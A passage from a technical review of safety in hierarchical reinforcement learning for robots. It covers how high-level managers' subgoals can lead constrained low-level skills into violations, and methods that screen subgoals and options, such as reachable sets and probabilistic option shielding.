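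*MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that picks up a can but ends with its arm raised and turned away from the bin it is carrying. The next skill cannot bring the can over the opening, so the placement fails. The program that checks each step had approved the pick-up because it considered only whether the robot was holding the can. *ManiSkillFormer* (2026), which gives each skill an explicit contract, describes a similar problem. A robot that grasps a cup by its edge from above cannot later tilt the cup to pour.

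*LodeStar* (2025) lists three ways that earlier work tried to reduce these failures: retraining a skill to start from the states in which the previous one stops, adjusting rewards so the end of one skill matches the start of the next, and learning a separate policy to bridge the gap. *SkillWeave* (2026) leaves the next skill unchanged and instead chooses among the movements the current skill proposes. It predicts where each movement would leave the robot and picks the one that ends closest to the starting positions in the next skill's demonstrations. This makes a good hand-off more likely but does not guarantee one. The comparison covers only the position of the arm, wrist and hand, so it would not detect a low battery or a person standing nearby.

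These experiments measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it is safe. A robot may stall after two steps without harming anyone, or knock over a glass on the way to finishing. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the usual scores for long household tasks depend only on where the objects end up, and so give little information about safety.

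*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks whole trajectories for excessive force, disturbed objects and other violations. Fifteen policies for tabletop tasks had success rates above 90%, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. If a robot performed ten tabletop tasks in a row, each with an independent 18% chance of a violation, 86% of these sequences would contain at least one violation. The benchmark does not test such sequences, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

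*SafeStage* (2026) distinguishes safety before, during and after a task, and finds that robots often complete the task while violating a safety requirement. Checks after the task are especially relevant to hierarchies because the next worker starts from the state the last one leaves.

None of these studies compares the safety violations of each skill run alone with those of the same skills run in sequence. Such a comparison would also have to account for runs that end early. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a low safety cost can mean either a safer path or an episode that ended before the robot reached its goal, so it reports cost together with task completion and episode length. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, finds a shortage of safety benchmarks in the field and warns that a robot can appear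 competent at every step while hidden risk builds up.

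## How a manager's subgoals can defeat a worker's constraint

Even without a bad hand-off, a worker that met its cost limit in training can exceed it later because the manager issues different subgoals. This risk depends on whether the limit applied to each subgoal separately or only to the average over the subgoals that came up during training.

### Every subgoal or the average subgoal

Suppose the delivery robot receives only two subgoals. Subgoal A is down an open corridor, and the trip there has no cost. Subgoal B is past the stairs, and the trip there has an average cost of 10. During training, the manager issues A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The average cost is $0.9\times0+0.1\times10=1$, so the worker meets a limit of 1. Then a department moves offices, and the manager starts to issue A and B equally often. The average cost rises to 5, although the worker behaves as before.

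In general, let $C(g)$ be the worker's expected cost for subgoal $g$, $p(g)$ the share of trips with that subgoal in training, and $q(g)$ its share under the new manager. If the training average was within the limit $d$ and costs are never negative, then

$$\sum_g q(g)\,C(g)\ \le\ d\,\max_g\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

The share of B grew by a factor of five, so the bound is 5, and the robot reaches it because A has zero cost. If a subgoal never came up in training, $p(g)$ is zero and there is no bound. To guarantee that it stays within the limit under any manager, the worker needs $C(g)\le d$ for each $g$ separately, since a manager could issue only the worst subgoal. The cost also depends on where a trip starts, so the constraint has to hold from every state in which the manager might issue the subgoal.

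The same distinction appears in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, separate methods that satisfy constraints in expectation over tasks, which is the weaker guarantee, from those that satisfy them uniformly across tasks. Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the weaker type. They bound the average constraint violation over tasks, and the bound improves as the tasks become more similar. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires the agent to satisfy its constraints in every state it visits.

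Each subgoal is a task for the worker. Many meta-learning agents must infer their task from experience, but the worker observes its subgoal, so it can learn to stand still when the subgoal is hopeless.

### Training on the worst subgoal

A Lagrange multiplier on average cost does not keep the cost of subgoal B within the limit. In the example, the average cost is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stops rising even though B still has a cost of 10.

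A separate multiplier for each subgoal would fix this in principle, but a rare subgoal's multiplier would get few updates. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent that adapts to a new task by remembering earlier episodes. Each episode had its own cost limit and multiplier, and the multipliers for later episodes received fewer updates, which destabilized training.

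If subgoals are continuous, the designer needs a neural network that outputs a multiplier for any subgoal. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a network for constraints on individual states. The usual update makes training oscillate severely, so the method trains the network to match a computed target. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the multiplier also grows without limit in any state from which no policy is safe, and suggests capping it.

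Moeini and colleagues use one multiplier but prevent good episodes from offsetting bad ones. In the example with two subgoals, A adds nothing to their penalty because it is within the limit, while B's full excess of 9 counts. The multiplier rises until even the worst case meets the limit. They prove that the policies this procedure settles on are the optimal policies within all the limits, provided that such a policy exists and some standard conditions hold.

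Ni and Kamgarpour start each new task from a single policy that is safe on every task. To find this policy, they suggest an existing method that computes each update from the task with the largest violation. They assume that some policy satisfies every task's constraint with a margin. They also make the training set large enough that a new task is almost always close to a training task. The equivalent for a worker would be to train on subgoals from across the range that the manager can use.

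Averaging the updates can also cause constraint violations. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) therefore projects the shared policy onto the region where every task's constraints hold.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) builds the stronger constraint into a worker's training. A four-legged robot learns thousands of walking skills, and the expected discounted sum of costs must be zero or less for every skill. The cost is positive only in unsafe states, such as a fall. But if upright states have negative costs, they can offset a fall. For example, ten upright steps at −0.2 outweigh one fallen step at 1. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) raises this objection to summed constraints in general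 and uses the largest future value instead of the sum.

### Other routes to a violation

A safe subgoal may have no safe path to it, as with the subgoals behind obstacles in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. If safety cost is only a penalty in the worker's reward, the worker may take the unsafe path, and the choice can depend on how far away the subgoal is. Suppose a robot is at the edge of a strip of wet floor that takes two steps to cross, with a penalty of 10 points per step. The robot moves 0.2 m per step, has 20 steps to reach its subgoal, and loses one point per step for each meter between it and the subgoal. If the subgoal is 0.5 m from the near edge of the strip, waiting at the edge loses 10 points and crossing loses about 20, so the robot waits. If the subgoal is 2 m away, waiting loses 40 points and crossing loses only 29, so the robot crosses.

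An error in the manager's map alone can cause this violation. A manager that is rewarded for deliveries but not penalized for safety costs has an additional reason to choose distant waypoints, because they get the robot across. Penalizing the manager for those costs removes that reason. A worker constraint that holds for every subgoal prevents the crossing, but may leave the robot waiting at the edge.

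Subgoals outside the worker's training range are risky even if the manager gains nothing from them. A worker that practiced trips of up to 5 m may behave unpredictably when the waypoint is 15 m away, and an untrained manager can issue such a waypoint by chance. Reward may even steer the manager away from these subgoals. In *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024), a hierarchy consistently outperformed a flat policy when simulated robots had to move at speeds outside the training range. The paper suggests that the manager relied on goals the worker could already achieve. But that result concerns performance, and a familiar, achievable subgoal can still be dangerous.

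The designer can prevent this by training the worker on the full range of subgoals or by limiting the manager to the range already covered. *SAFER* takes the second approach. Its manager issues a vector at each time step, and a fixed network turns the vector into an action. *SAFER* proves that some range of vectors around zero produces only safe actions, so any manager confined to that range is safe. The proof assumes that a safe action always exists and that the network has learned its training objective optimally. In practice, the range comes from recorded data, and the experiments allowed up to 15% unsafe actions.

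The goal space may also omit the variable that makes a state dangerous. A waypoint 1 m before the stairs is safe if the delivery robot arrives at 0.4 m/s, but at 1.2 m/s it cannot brake in time. A manager that specifies only positions issues the same subgoal in both cases. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* mentions a robot that accelerates too much on its way to a safe subgoal. The paper's worker trains on imagined trajectories to avoid such violations, but the cost model scores each imagined state using only the variables in the goal space. If those are only positions, excess speed affects the predicted cost mainly by changing where the robot goes.

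This failure can occur without any reward for the manager, although a bonus for fast deliveries would favor waypoints that the robot reaches at speed. Applying the safety cost to the manager is only a partial remedy, because the manager can learn to keep waypoints away from the stairs but cannot request a slower approach. A complete remedy constrains the worker's full state, including speed, for every subgoal.

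A manager can defeat a worker's budget by reissuing subgoals if the budget resets with each one. If the worker may spend $b$ per subgoal and the manager issues a new subgoal every $k$ steps, the total over $T$ steps can reach $bT/k$. With a budget of 2 per subgoal and 100 steps, the total can reach 10 if subgoals last 20 steps and 40 if they last 5. If they last 2 steps, the robot can spend every step on the stairs without exceeding its budget.

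A manager can reset the worker's budget by accident if a noisy position sensor makes it correct its waypoint every few steps. A manager that controls its own timing and earns reward for speed could also learn to do this, because each reset permits another shortcut. The agent in Moeini and colleagues starts every episode with a full budget, which is correct because their limit applies to each episode. If a designer reused that scheme but treated each subgoal as an episode, every new subgoal would reset the budget. The budget must carry over when the subgoal changes, as it does between options in COBeTS. Penalizing the manager for safety cost reduces its incentive to reissue subgoals but does not cap the total cost.

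If the manager sets a subgoal beyond the safe boundary, the worker keeps attempting actions that its action filter has to override. With a perfect filter, the robot only gets stuck. But suppose model errors give the filter a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step near the boundary. A trip with 10 such steps has a 0.1% chance of a violation, while a robot that spends 1,000 steps trying to cross the boundary has a chance of about 9.5%. A manager that has no information about where the boundary is can cause this even if its reward doesn't favor such subgoals. A reward for short routes makes it more likely, since short routes often run along the boundary.

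Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a manager that addresses this problem directly by learning to minimize the filter's interventions. Penalizing only violations would teach the manager little, because violations are so rare. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* includes the safety constraints in the manager's reward and also protects every skill with barrier functions.

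### Tests with changing goals

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues made safety independent of the goal by training a safety policy that never receives the goal as an input. That policy first learns in simulation to return the system to a central safe region. A second policy then learns to pursue goals. The safety policy takes over when it estimates that recovery would take too long in the worst 10% of cases, or when the system gets too close to failure.

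They tested this on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target position, and on a simulated drone. The goal-seeking policy started untrained, so the safety policy had to correct nearly random behavior at first. In 12 training runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart made between 0 and 27 fatal mistakes per run. In nine runs of a million steps each, the drone made at most 7 per run. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unconstrained policy, partly because some goals were near the edge of the track.

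The number of failures depended mainly on the safety policy's training. One safety policy had no failures with the cart in any of its three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. Every cart failure occurred after the safety policy had taken control. In a typical case, the policy's value estimates differed widely from one another before the failure, which suggests that it had rarely trained in such states. Switching to the safety policy earlier prevented all cart failures, but the cart then reached few of its goals. The experiment drew goals from the same uniform distribution throughout, so it tested many goals but not a change in how often each goal came up.

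Moeini and colleagues tested their agent on tasks with both goals and obstacles moved outside the training range, in a gridworld and in simulations of a point robot and a car. They report that reward rose and cost fell as the agent gained experience with the new layout. The agent was therefore less safe in its first episodes there, which is also when a worker under a new manager would be at greatest risk. Since goals and obstacles moved together, the test does not isolate the effect of changing the goals.

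Standard scores can hide a dangerous subgoal when they are averaged over many goals. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) evaluates goal-seeking robots on 12 tasks by the time they spend at the goal, how long they survive, and the share of episodes in which they reach the goal. If a robot survived all 1,000 steps for 90% of goals but only 100 steps for the rest, its average survival would still be 910 steps. That average would fall sharply under a new manager that favored the dangerous goals. Reporting results for each goal, or at least the worst ones, would reveal the problem before such a manager was used.

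### Deliberately harmful commands

The most direct test of a hostile manager comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. Their worker was a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had performed well in an underground robotics competition. They trained an adversary to make the robot fall by issuing velocity commands of up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and 0.5 rad/s for turning, adding errors of up to 3° to its orientation estimate, and pushing its feet with up to 15 N. The adversary could change each of these only gradually.

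| What the adversary controlled | Could it make the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Commands only | No |
| Orientation errors only | No |
| Forces only | No |
| Any two of these | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

Bad commands within the permitted range thus did not topple this worker on their own. Combined with orientation errors of up to 3°, they toppled it in simulation and destabilized the real robot on flat ground. With errors of up to 2°, they did neither. The larger errors are realistic, since the robot's orientation estimates were sometimes off by almost 3° during ordinary indoor walking. A worker that withstands every command in a test with accurate sensors may therefore still fail under the same commands in use.

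The terrain also gave the adversary new ways to make the robot fall. On simulated stairs, it first turned the robot and steered it toward an edge, which it did not do on flat ground. A manager also chooses where the worker goes, so a worker that is safe under all commands on level floors may not be safe near stairs.

Random testing would probably miss such failures. In a test with a simpler walking policy, random pushes to the body caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary's pushes caused a fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple this robot with pushes and commands. Three succeeded, taking 4 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a trained adversary.

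Further training largely fixed these weaknesses. Shi and colleagues exposed the competition policy to the adversary in 5% of its simulated training. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the policy followed commands about as accurately as before. This result supports training workers against the worst commands, although some harmful command sequences may remain.

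### Whether managers learn to exploit workers

No published experiment appears to show a manager learning from task reward to exploit a safety-constrained worker. Shi and colleagues rewarded their adversary for causing falls, whereas an ordinary manager earns reward for completing tasks. This difference matters even if the manager is hostile, because an adversary given the negative of the walking policy's reward did not learn to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues explain that this objective leads the adversary to make the robot walk badly instead.

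The closest example of a manager undoing a worker's training involves natural movement. *ASE* (2022) trains a worker to move a simulated character naturally under any skill command, then trains a manager to perform a new task by issuing these commands. The manager can still cause jittery, unnatural motion, especially when it changes the command drastically from one step to the next. Training the worker to behave well under each command therefore did not guarantee good behavior under every sequence of commands. Adding a score for natural motion to the manager's reward improved the result, a fix similar to penalizing the manager for safety violations. But the paper does not show that unnatural motion got the manager more reward, so the jitter may be a side effect rather than exploitation.

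The experiments in *SAFER* measure safety under managers that train on task reward alone. A robot arm had to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. The experiments compared SAFER with PARROT, an earlier method that learns skills only from safe, successful examples, and with an agent without learned skills. In the first of six tasks, a manager averaged 6,332 violations in 50,000 steps with PARROT's skills and 610 with SAFER's. The agent without skills averaged 2,045.

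PARROT's skills thus tripled violations in that task, but its manager never completed the task, so it gained nothing from the violations. Poor exploration or unfamiliar commands explain them better than learned exploitation does. The effect was also inconsistent, because PARROT had fewer violations than the agent without skills in three of the other five tasks. SAFER's managers violated the constraint in at most 3.4% of steps in any task, well below the 15% of unsafe actions that the permitted range allowed. However, they had only 50,000 steps to learn, and touching the container may not have helped them finish sooner.

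A direct test would need a task in which violating the constraint increases task reward. Researchers could freeze a worker that meets its safety cost limit only on average, then train one manager on task reward alone and another on task reward minus safety cost. If the first manager learned to issue subgoals with high safety costs more often than the second, and earned more task reward by doing so, that would be evidence that it had learned to exploit the worker's constraint.

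## Screening subgoals and options before they are issued

A designer who cannot trust the manager's commands can have each one checked before the worker receives it. CoSHRL's manager does this when it rejects a leg that would push the predicted cost over the limit. Two other kinds of check cover the worker's execution of a command in more detail. One computes every state the worker could pass through and rejects the command if any is dangerous. The other estimates the probability that an option will finish without a violation and makes the manager less likely to choose risky options.

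### Reachable sets and tracking error

The reachable set of a command contains all the states the system could pass through while carrying it out. If none of these states is hazardous, the command is safe however the worker drifts. Computing this set for a full model of the robot is slow, so most methods build it from a path planned with a simple model and a bound on the tracking error, which is how far the real robot strays from that path.

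Suppose the delivery robot is 0.6 m wide and the manager sends it down the middle of a corridor that is 1.4 m wide. The planned path leaves 0.4 m of clearance on each side, but the robot can stray by up to 0.5 m. Its reachable set therefore extends 0.1 m into both walls, and the check rejects the command. A check of only the waypoint or the planned path would have accepted it. The robot might well have got through, because 0.5 m is the worst case and the check ignores how rarely it occurs. If the robot strays by at most 0.3 m when it drives slowly, the manager can issue a slower version of the command, which passes with 0.1 m to spare.

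The designer can also apply the bound in advance by shrinking the space in which the manager plans. If $X$ is the set of safe positions for the robot's center and $E$ the set of possible tracking errors, the manager may use only the positions

$$Z_{\text{safe}}=\{\,z : z+e\in X \ \text{ for every } e\in E\,\}$$

In the corridor, the robot's center must stay within 0.4 m of the middle. Taking 0.5 m off each side of that range leaves no room, so no path through the corridor is permitted. In a corridor 2 m wide, the center can be up to 0.7 m from the middle, so after the same reduction the manager may plan within 0.2 m of the middle.

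*Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) learns the tracking controller and its error bound together. A function $V(e)$ measures the size of the error $e$, and the controller must reduce $V$ whenever $V\ge1$, for every permitted command and disturbance. An error that starts where $V\le1$ therefore stays there. Neural networks represent both the controller and $V$. After each round of training, a solver searches for cases that violate the condition, and any it finds are added to the training data.

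In simulation, a quadrotor with ten state variables followed paths from a planner that modeled only its position. The planner enlarged the obstacles by the error bound, and the quadrotor avoided them all. However, the certificate covers only the region the solver searched, up to the solver's numerical precision, and the algorithm returns its latest controller after a maximum number of rounds even if counterexamples remain. The bound holds only if the error starts inside the region. If the manager suddenly moves the start of the planned path away from the robot, the error may exceed the bound immediately.

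### Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), Shao and colleagues place a safety check between a learning agent and the controller that moves the robot. The agent picks the parameters of a short trajectory for the controller to follow. Before the robot moves, RTS adds the set of tracking errors to the reachable set of the planned trajectory and checks whether the result overlaps any obstacles. If it does, RTS samples other parameters and uses the safe ones closest to the agent's choice. If it finds none, the robot continues with the braking maneuver from its previous plan.

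Shao and colleagues developed RTS to prevent collisions while an agent learns by trial and error. The method needs a known model of the robot and obstacles that stay still, so it does not account for a person who steps into the corridor after the check. The bound on tracking error also comes from samples, so an error larger than any sampled could still occur.

### Reachable sets learned from data

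A trained worker often has no equations from which to compute a reachable set. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, learn one by watching the worker. One of their workers is a simulated boat whose policy was trained to reach goals but not to avoid obstacles. Their method, NeuralPARC, has three stages:

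1. It records 5,000 trips with random headings and goal positions, and trains a small neural network to predict the boat's path over the next ten seconds from the command.
2. It compares predictions with sampled trips and notes the largest error in each tenth of a second.
3. Once it has the positions of the obstacles and the goal region, it enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal region by these errors. It then looks for commands whose predicted path ends in the smaller goal region and misses the larger obstacles.

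In 100 runs with large disturbances, every command that passed the check took the boat to its goal without a collision. The policy had not changed, so all the obstacle avoidance came from the choice of command. But finding the first safe command took 71 seconds on average and up to 166 seconds, far too long for a manager that decides every few seconds.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the number of error samples. If a designer uses the largest error from 99 independent trips as the bound, the next trip has a 1% chance of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one of the next 50 trips exceeds it is about a third. Both figures assume that new commands resemble the sampled ones. Chung and colleagues sample commands uniformly, but a manager may prefer commands that the worker follows badly.

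*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes the probability explicit. It uses test trajectories to put a margin around the predicted state at each step, then checks whether any states within that margin are unsafe. The margins have to hold jointly over the whole trajectory, because if each of twenty margins held with probability 99% on its own, the worker could leave at least one of them on up to 20% of trajectories.

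A set of this kind may also omit much of what the worker could reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such a set can contain a future sample with the required probability and still be far from the full reachable set. A set that covers 95% of trips could leave out the stairs even if the worker drives over them on the other 5%.

Fixed worst-case bounds, by contrast, make the manager avoid corridors that the robot could usually cross. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024) therefore predicts the tracking error from the robot's recent errors, using data from massively parallel simulation. A longer error history made the predictions much more accurate. A robot that has been tracking its path closely might have a predicted error of 0.3 m and be allowed into the corridor, while the same robot might be kept out just after a bump. However, the robot is only expected, not guaranteed,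 to stay within the predicted error.

### Whether a subgoal can be reached

Some hierarchies already screen subgoals for feasibility rather than safety. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* builds on an algorithm that trains the manager to choose subgoals within about $k$ steps of the current state. A network maps states to points, and two states count as close enough if their points are less than a set distance apart. *HERAKLES* (2025) instead estimates whether the low-level policy can reliably complete a subgoal, and offers the manager only the subgoals that the policy is likely to complete.

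These checks test whether the worker will reach a subgoal, not whether its path is safe. A doorway across the stairwell may be close, and a worker that drives over the top step may reach it every time, so the doorway passes both checks. If the worker learns more shortcuts over the stairs, more subgoals will pass. NeuralPARC checks arrival and safety separately. It first computes which commands end in the goal region, then removes those whose path might touch an obstacle.

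HERAKLES also has an exploration setting that prevents it from excluding subgoals permanently, because a worker never improves at a subgoal that it never practices. In a safety check, a similar exception would let through commands flagged as dangerous.

### Probabilistic Option Shielding

Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), by Ascari and colleagues, needs no model of how the environment changes. It starts from a program of safety rules that estimates the probability $p(s,a)$ that a single action is safe. In the LogiCity simulator, the program receives sensor readings for the four neighboring cells. Moving into a cell with a pedestrian or into a military zone is unsafe, and stopping is always safe.

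The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over all the steps it takes:

$$p(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ o\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. An option that always takes three steps with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 has a safety of 0.72. If it takes this route half the time and a completely safe one otherwise, its safety is 0.86.

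Calculating the expectation exactly would require the environment's transition probabilities. POS learns an estimate $\hat p$ instead, which Ascari and colleagues call the safety critic. After each step of an option, the critic moves its estimate for the previous state toward a target:

$$y_t=p(s_t,a_t)\Big[\beta_o(s_{t+1})+\big(1-\beta_o(s_{t+1})\big)\,\hat p(s_{t+1},o)\Big]$$

$$\hat p(s_t,o)\leftarrow\hat p(s_t,o)+\eta\,\big[y_t-\hat p(s_t,o)\big]$$

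Here $\beta_o$ is the option's stopping rule and $\eta$ is a step size. The target applies the earlier recursion for option safety to the one next state that the agent reached, so stopping there contributes a factor of 1. In the three-step example, the estimate for the last step approaches 0.8, and those for the two earlier steps then approach 0.72. The estimate at the state where the manager makes its choice thus comes to reflect a danger that occurs later.

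The shield multiplies the manager's probability $\mu(o\mid s)$ of choosing each option by that option's safety, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\mu^{+}(o\mid s)=\frac{p(s,o)\,\mu(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}p(s,o')\,\mu(o'\mid s)}$$

In the LogiCity tests, the agent had to reach a fixed goal, and in half of the episodes pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map also had a military zone. The manager had four options, one for driving to the next intersection in each direction. On the smaller map, each move had a 30% chance of repeating the previous one, so the agent could slide into a pedestrian after trying to turn. Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. The table shows how many fewer violations POS had during training.

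| Map | Compared with | Critic learned online | Critic learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety mechanism | 87% fewer | Almost no violations |
| Large | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 83% fewer | Almost no violations |
| Small | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small | Options with a penalty in the reward | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
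| Small | Single actions with a one-step shield | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |

POS also learned to reach the goal on both maps. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so only the small map gives a fair comparison between shielding actions and shielding options. The pretrained critic has an advantage because it begins with experience that the others must gather during the measured run.

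The percentages do not show how many violations remained. In the tuning runs on the large map, the chosen version of the Lagrange method had about 773 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130. A stricter Lagrange version had 206 but never reached the goal. POS with an online critic took about a third longer to train than the Lagrange method on the large map.

The results assume predefined options, correct safety rules, and noise-free sensors. If a sensor misses a pedestrian, the program treats the step as safe, and the critic learns the same mistake. Small errors compound over long options. If the program gives each of twenty steps a safety of 0.99 when the correct value is 0.97, the option scores 0.82 instead of 0.54. The rule that stopping is always safe suits an agent that moves one cell at a time, but a car on a busy road may cause a collision by stopping.

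### When every option is dangerous

Suppose the manager has two options with safety 0.9 and 0.1 and would choose each half the time. The shield multiplies each probability by the option's safety and rescales the results to sum to one, so the manager now chooses the safer option 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time. The chance of a violation falls from 50% to 18%. If both options have a safety of 0.1, the rescaling cancels the multiplication. The manager still chooses each option half the time, and the chance of a violation stays at 90%.

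The shield therefore compares options with one another without requiring a minimum level of safety. An option is certain to be excluded only if its safety is exactly zero and an alternative exists. For the same reason, a new critic offers no protection. One version stores its estimates in a table and starts them all at 0.5, so at first the shield leaves the manager's choices unchanged.

A strong preference for an option can also outweigh its safety score. If the manager would choose the option with safety 0.1 in 99% of cases without the shield, it still chooses that option in 92% of cases with the shield. In LogiCity, a violation ends the episode before the agent earns its reward, so the manager also learns from reward to avoid violations. Where a violation offers a shortcut to more reward, training on reward would encourage violations.

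*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* has a similar weakness, because it executes a skill even if all the skills it sampled have a high risk. Before the agent acts, the method samples a batch of skills, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk, and samples the next batch from around them. After several rounds, it executes a skill from the final group. This finds the safer skills when a batch is mixed.

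### Options that end in a hopeless state

The product covers only the option itself, not what happens after it ends. Suppose one option takes the robot safely to a landing from which both onward options have a safety of 0.1. Another option has a safety of 0.9 and leads to a hall from which every onward option is safe. The first option scores 1 and the second 0.9, but over two decisions the robot has a 10% chance of staying safe through the landing and a 90% chance through the hall.

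With equal preferences, the shield makes the manager choose the landing about 53% of the time. The shield therefore lowers the overall chance of a safe run from 50% to about 48%, even though every score is correct.

The small LogiCity map allows a milder version of this problem. If an option ends at an intersection while the agent is moving toward a pedestrian in the next cell, the agent has a 30% chance of sliding forward on its next move. That risk counts against the next option, by which time the manager can no longer avoid it. The critic also cannot estimate the risk accurately, because its only inputs are the agent's position and whether it is school time. It gives two agents at the same intersection the same scores even if only one of them arrived heading for the pedestrian. The car that hands over control at 10 m/s with 6 m to go is a more serious case, since its first worker would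 score 1.

A skill that causes no immediate violation may still end close to one, so *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* labels these skills as unknown instead of safe when training its risk predictor. This avoids teaching the predictor that they are harmless, but it does not identify the ones that end in danger.

### Thresholds, backup options and final states

A threshold adds the minimum standard that the shield lacks. If the designer requires a safety of at least 0.8, the manager can still choose an option with 0.9 but no longer one with 0.1. If both options have 0.1, the manager has no option to choose, so the designer also has to supply a backup. A threshold on each option also doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, because small risks accumulate over many options.

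The backup must be safe from the current state. In LogiCity, all four options drive to another intersection, so the manager cannot choose to wait. Even a waiting option would not help a car that is already too close to brake in time. The system must check that a safe backup exists before it commits to the next command.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) screens plans for robots that learn from demonstrations. A learned policy proposes a short plan, and a filter accepts the next part only if the whole volume the robot would sweep through is clear and the robot could stop safely from the point where that part ends. Otherwise, the robot carries out the safe stop stored with the previous plan. Since every accepted plan comes with a safe stop, the robot always has one available. An option that led to a hopeless state would fail this test even if its own score were 1.

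With the filter, the robots in these tests had no collisions, compared with collision rates of 5–35% for the policies without it. Some of the most successful policies did worse with the filter, because they had succeeded by violating the constraints. A few weaker policies completed more tasks safely with it. The method assumes that the exact positions of the robot and the objects around it are known.

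A backup can steer the system to a safe region instead of stopping it immediately. The predictive safety filters described in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) accept a command if a safe path leads from the resulting state to a small region where a simple controller can keep the system. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the policy that steers the system to such a region. Only the region and its simple controller need a proof of safety, because the method checks in simulation whether the learned policy reaches the region safely in time.

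The third remedy is to add the value of the final state to the option's score. In the critic's target, the designer would replace the factor of 1 for stopping with the safety of the best option available in the state where the current one stops:

$$y_t=p(s_t,a_t)\Big[\beta_o(s_{t+1})\,\max_{o'}\hat p(s_{t+1},o')+\big(1-\beta_o(s_{t+1})\big)\,\hat p(s_{t+1},o)\Big]$$

The landing would then score 0.1 and the hall 0.9, so with equal preferences the manager would choose the hall 90% of the time. The designer must also set where the calculation ends, such as at the goal or after a fixed number of decisions. Otherwise, the score would shrink toward zero even for a robot whose options all have a safety of 0.99.

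This version assumes that the manager will pick the safest option next time, which it may not do if another option earns more reward. Averaging over the manager's choices would be more realistic, but the scores would then change whenever the manager changed, and POS would lose the advantage of a critic that can learn from data collected under any manager.

For a ban on unsafe states, the value of the final state is simpler because it only has to indicate whether any safe continuation exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to estimate this value because computing it for each new scene takes too long. Planners can then accept only paths that end in a state with a positive value. In simulations and on real ground and aerial robots, collision avoidance improved most when the planner could look only a short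 way ahead or when the obstacles moved.

The networks learn only a correction, which the method subtracts from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The delivery robot needs 1.44 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, so the correct value at 1 m from the stairs is $1-1.44=-0.44$, and a path may not end there. The correction is never negative, so no network error can make a position inside a detected obstacle count as safe. An error can still make a state outside the obstacle count as safe when the robot can no longer stop in time. If the learned correction were 0.9 instead of 1.44, the value would be 0.1, and the planner would accept the path.

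## Constraining both levels, and experiments that remove one

Some systems train both levels to avoid danger, because a screened subgoal is safe only if the worker behaves as predicted on the way there, and even a careful worker needs a subgoal it can reach safely. Removing the safety mechanism from one level at a time shows how much each contributes to safety.

### How ITES trains both levels

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov describe such a system, ITES, in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The manager issues a subgoal every $k$ steps, and the worker earns reward for getting close to that subgoal. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per episode should stay within a limit $d$.

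ITES learns two models from experience. The cost model $C_M(g,s)$ estimates the probability that a nearby position $g$ is safe, given what the robot observes in state $s$. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both start with data from 30,000 random steps. At that point, the cost model in one maze detected only 20–30% of the hazardous states. It needed about 500,000 steps to become accurate, so neither level had much protection early in training.

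The manager learns to choose a subgoal $g$ on the way to the final goal $G$ by minimizing

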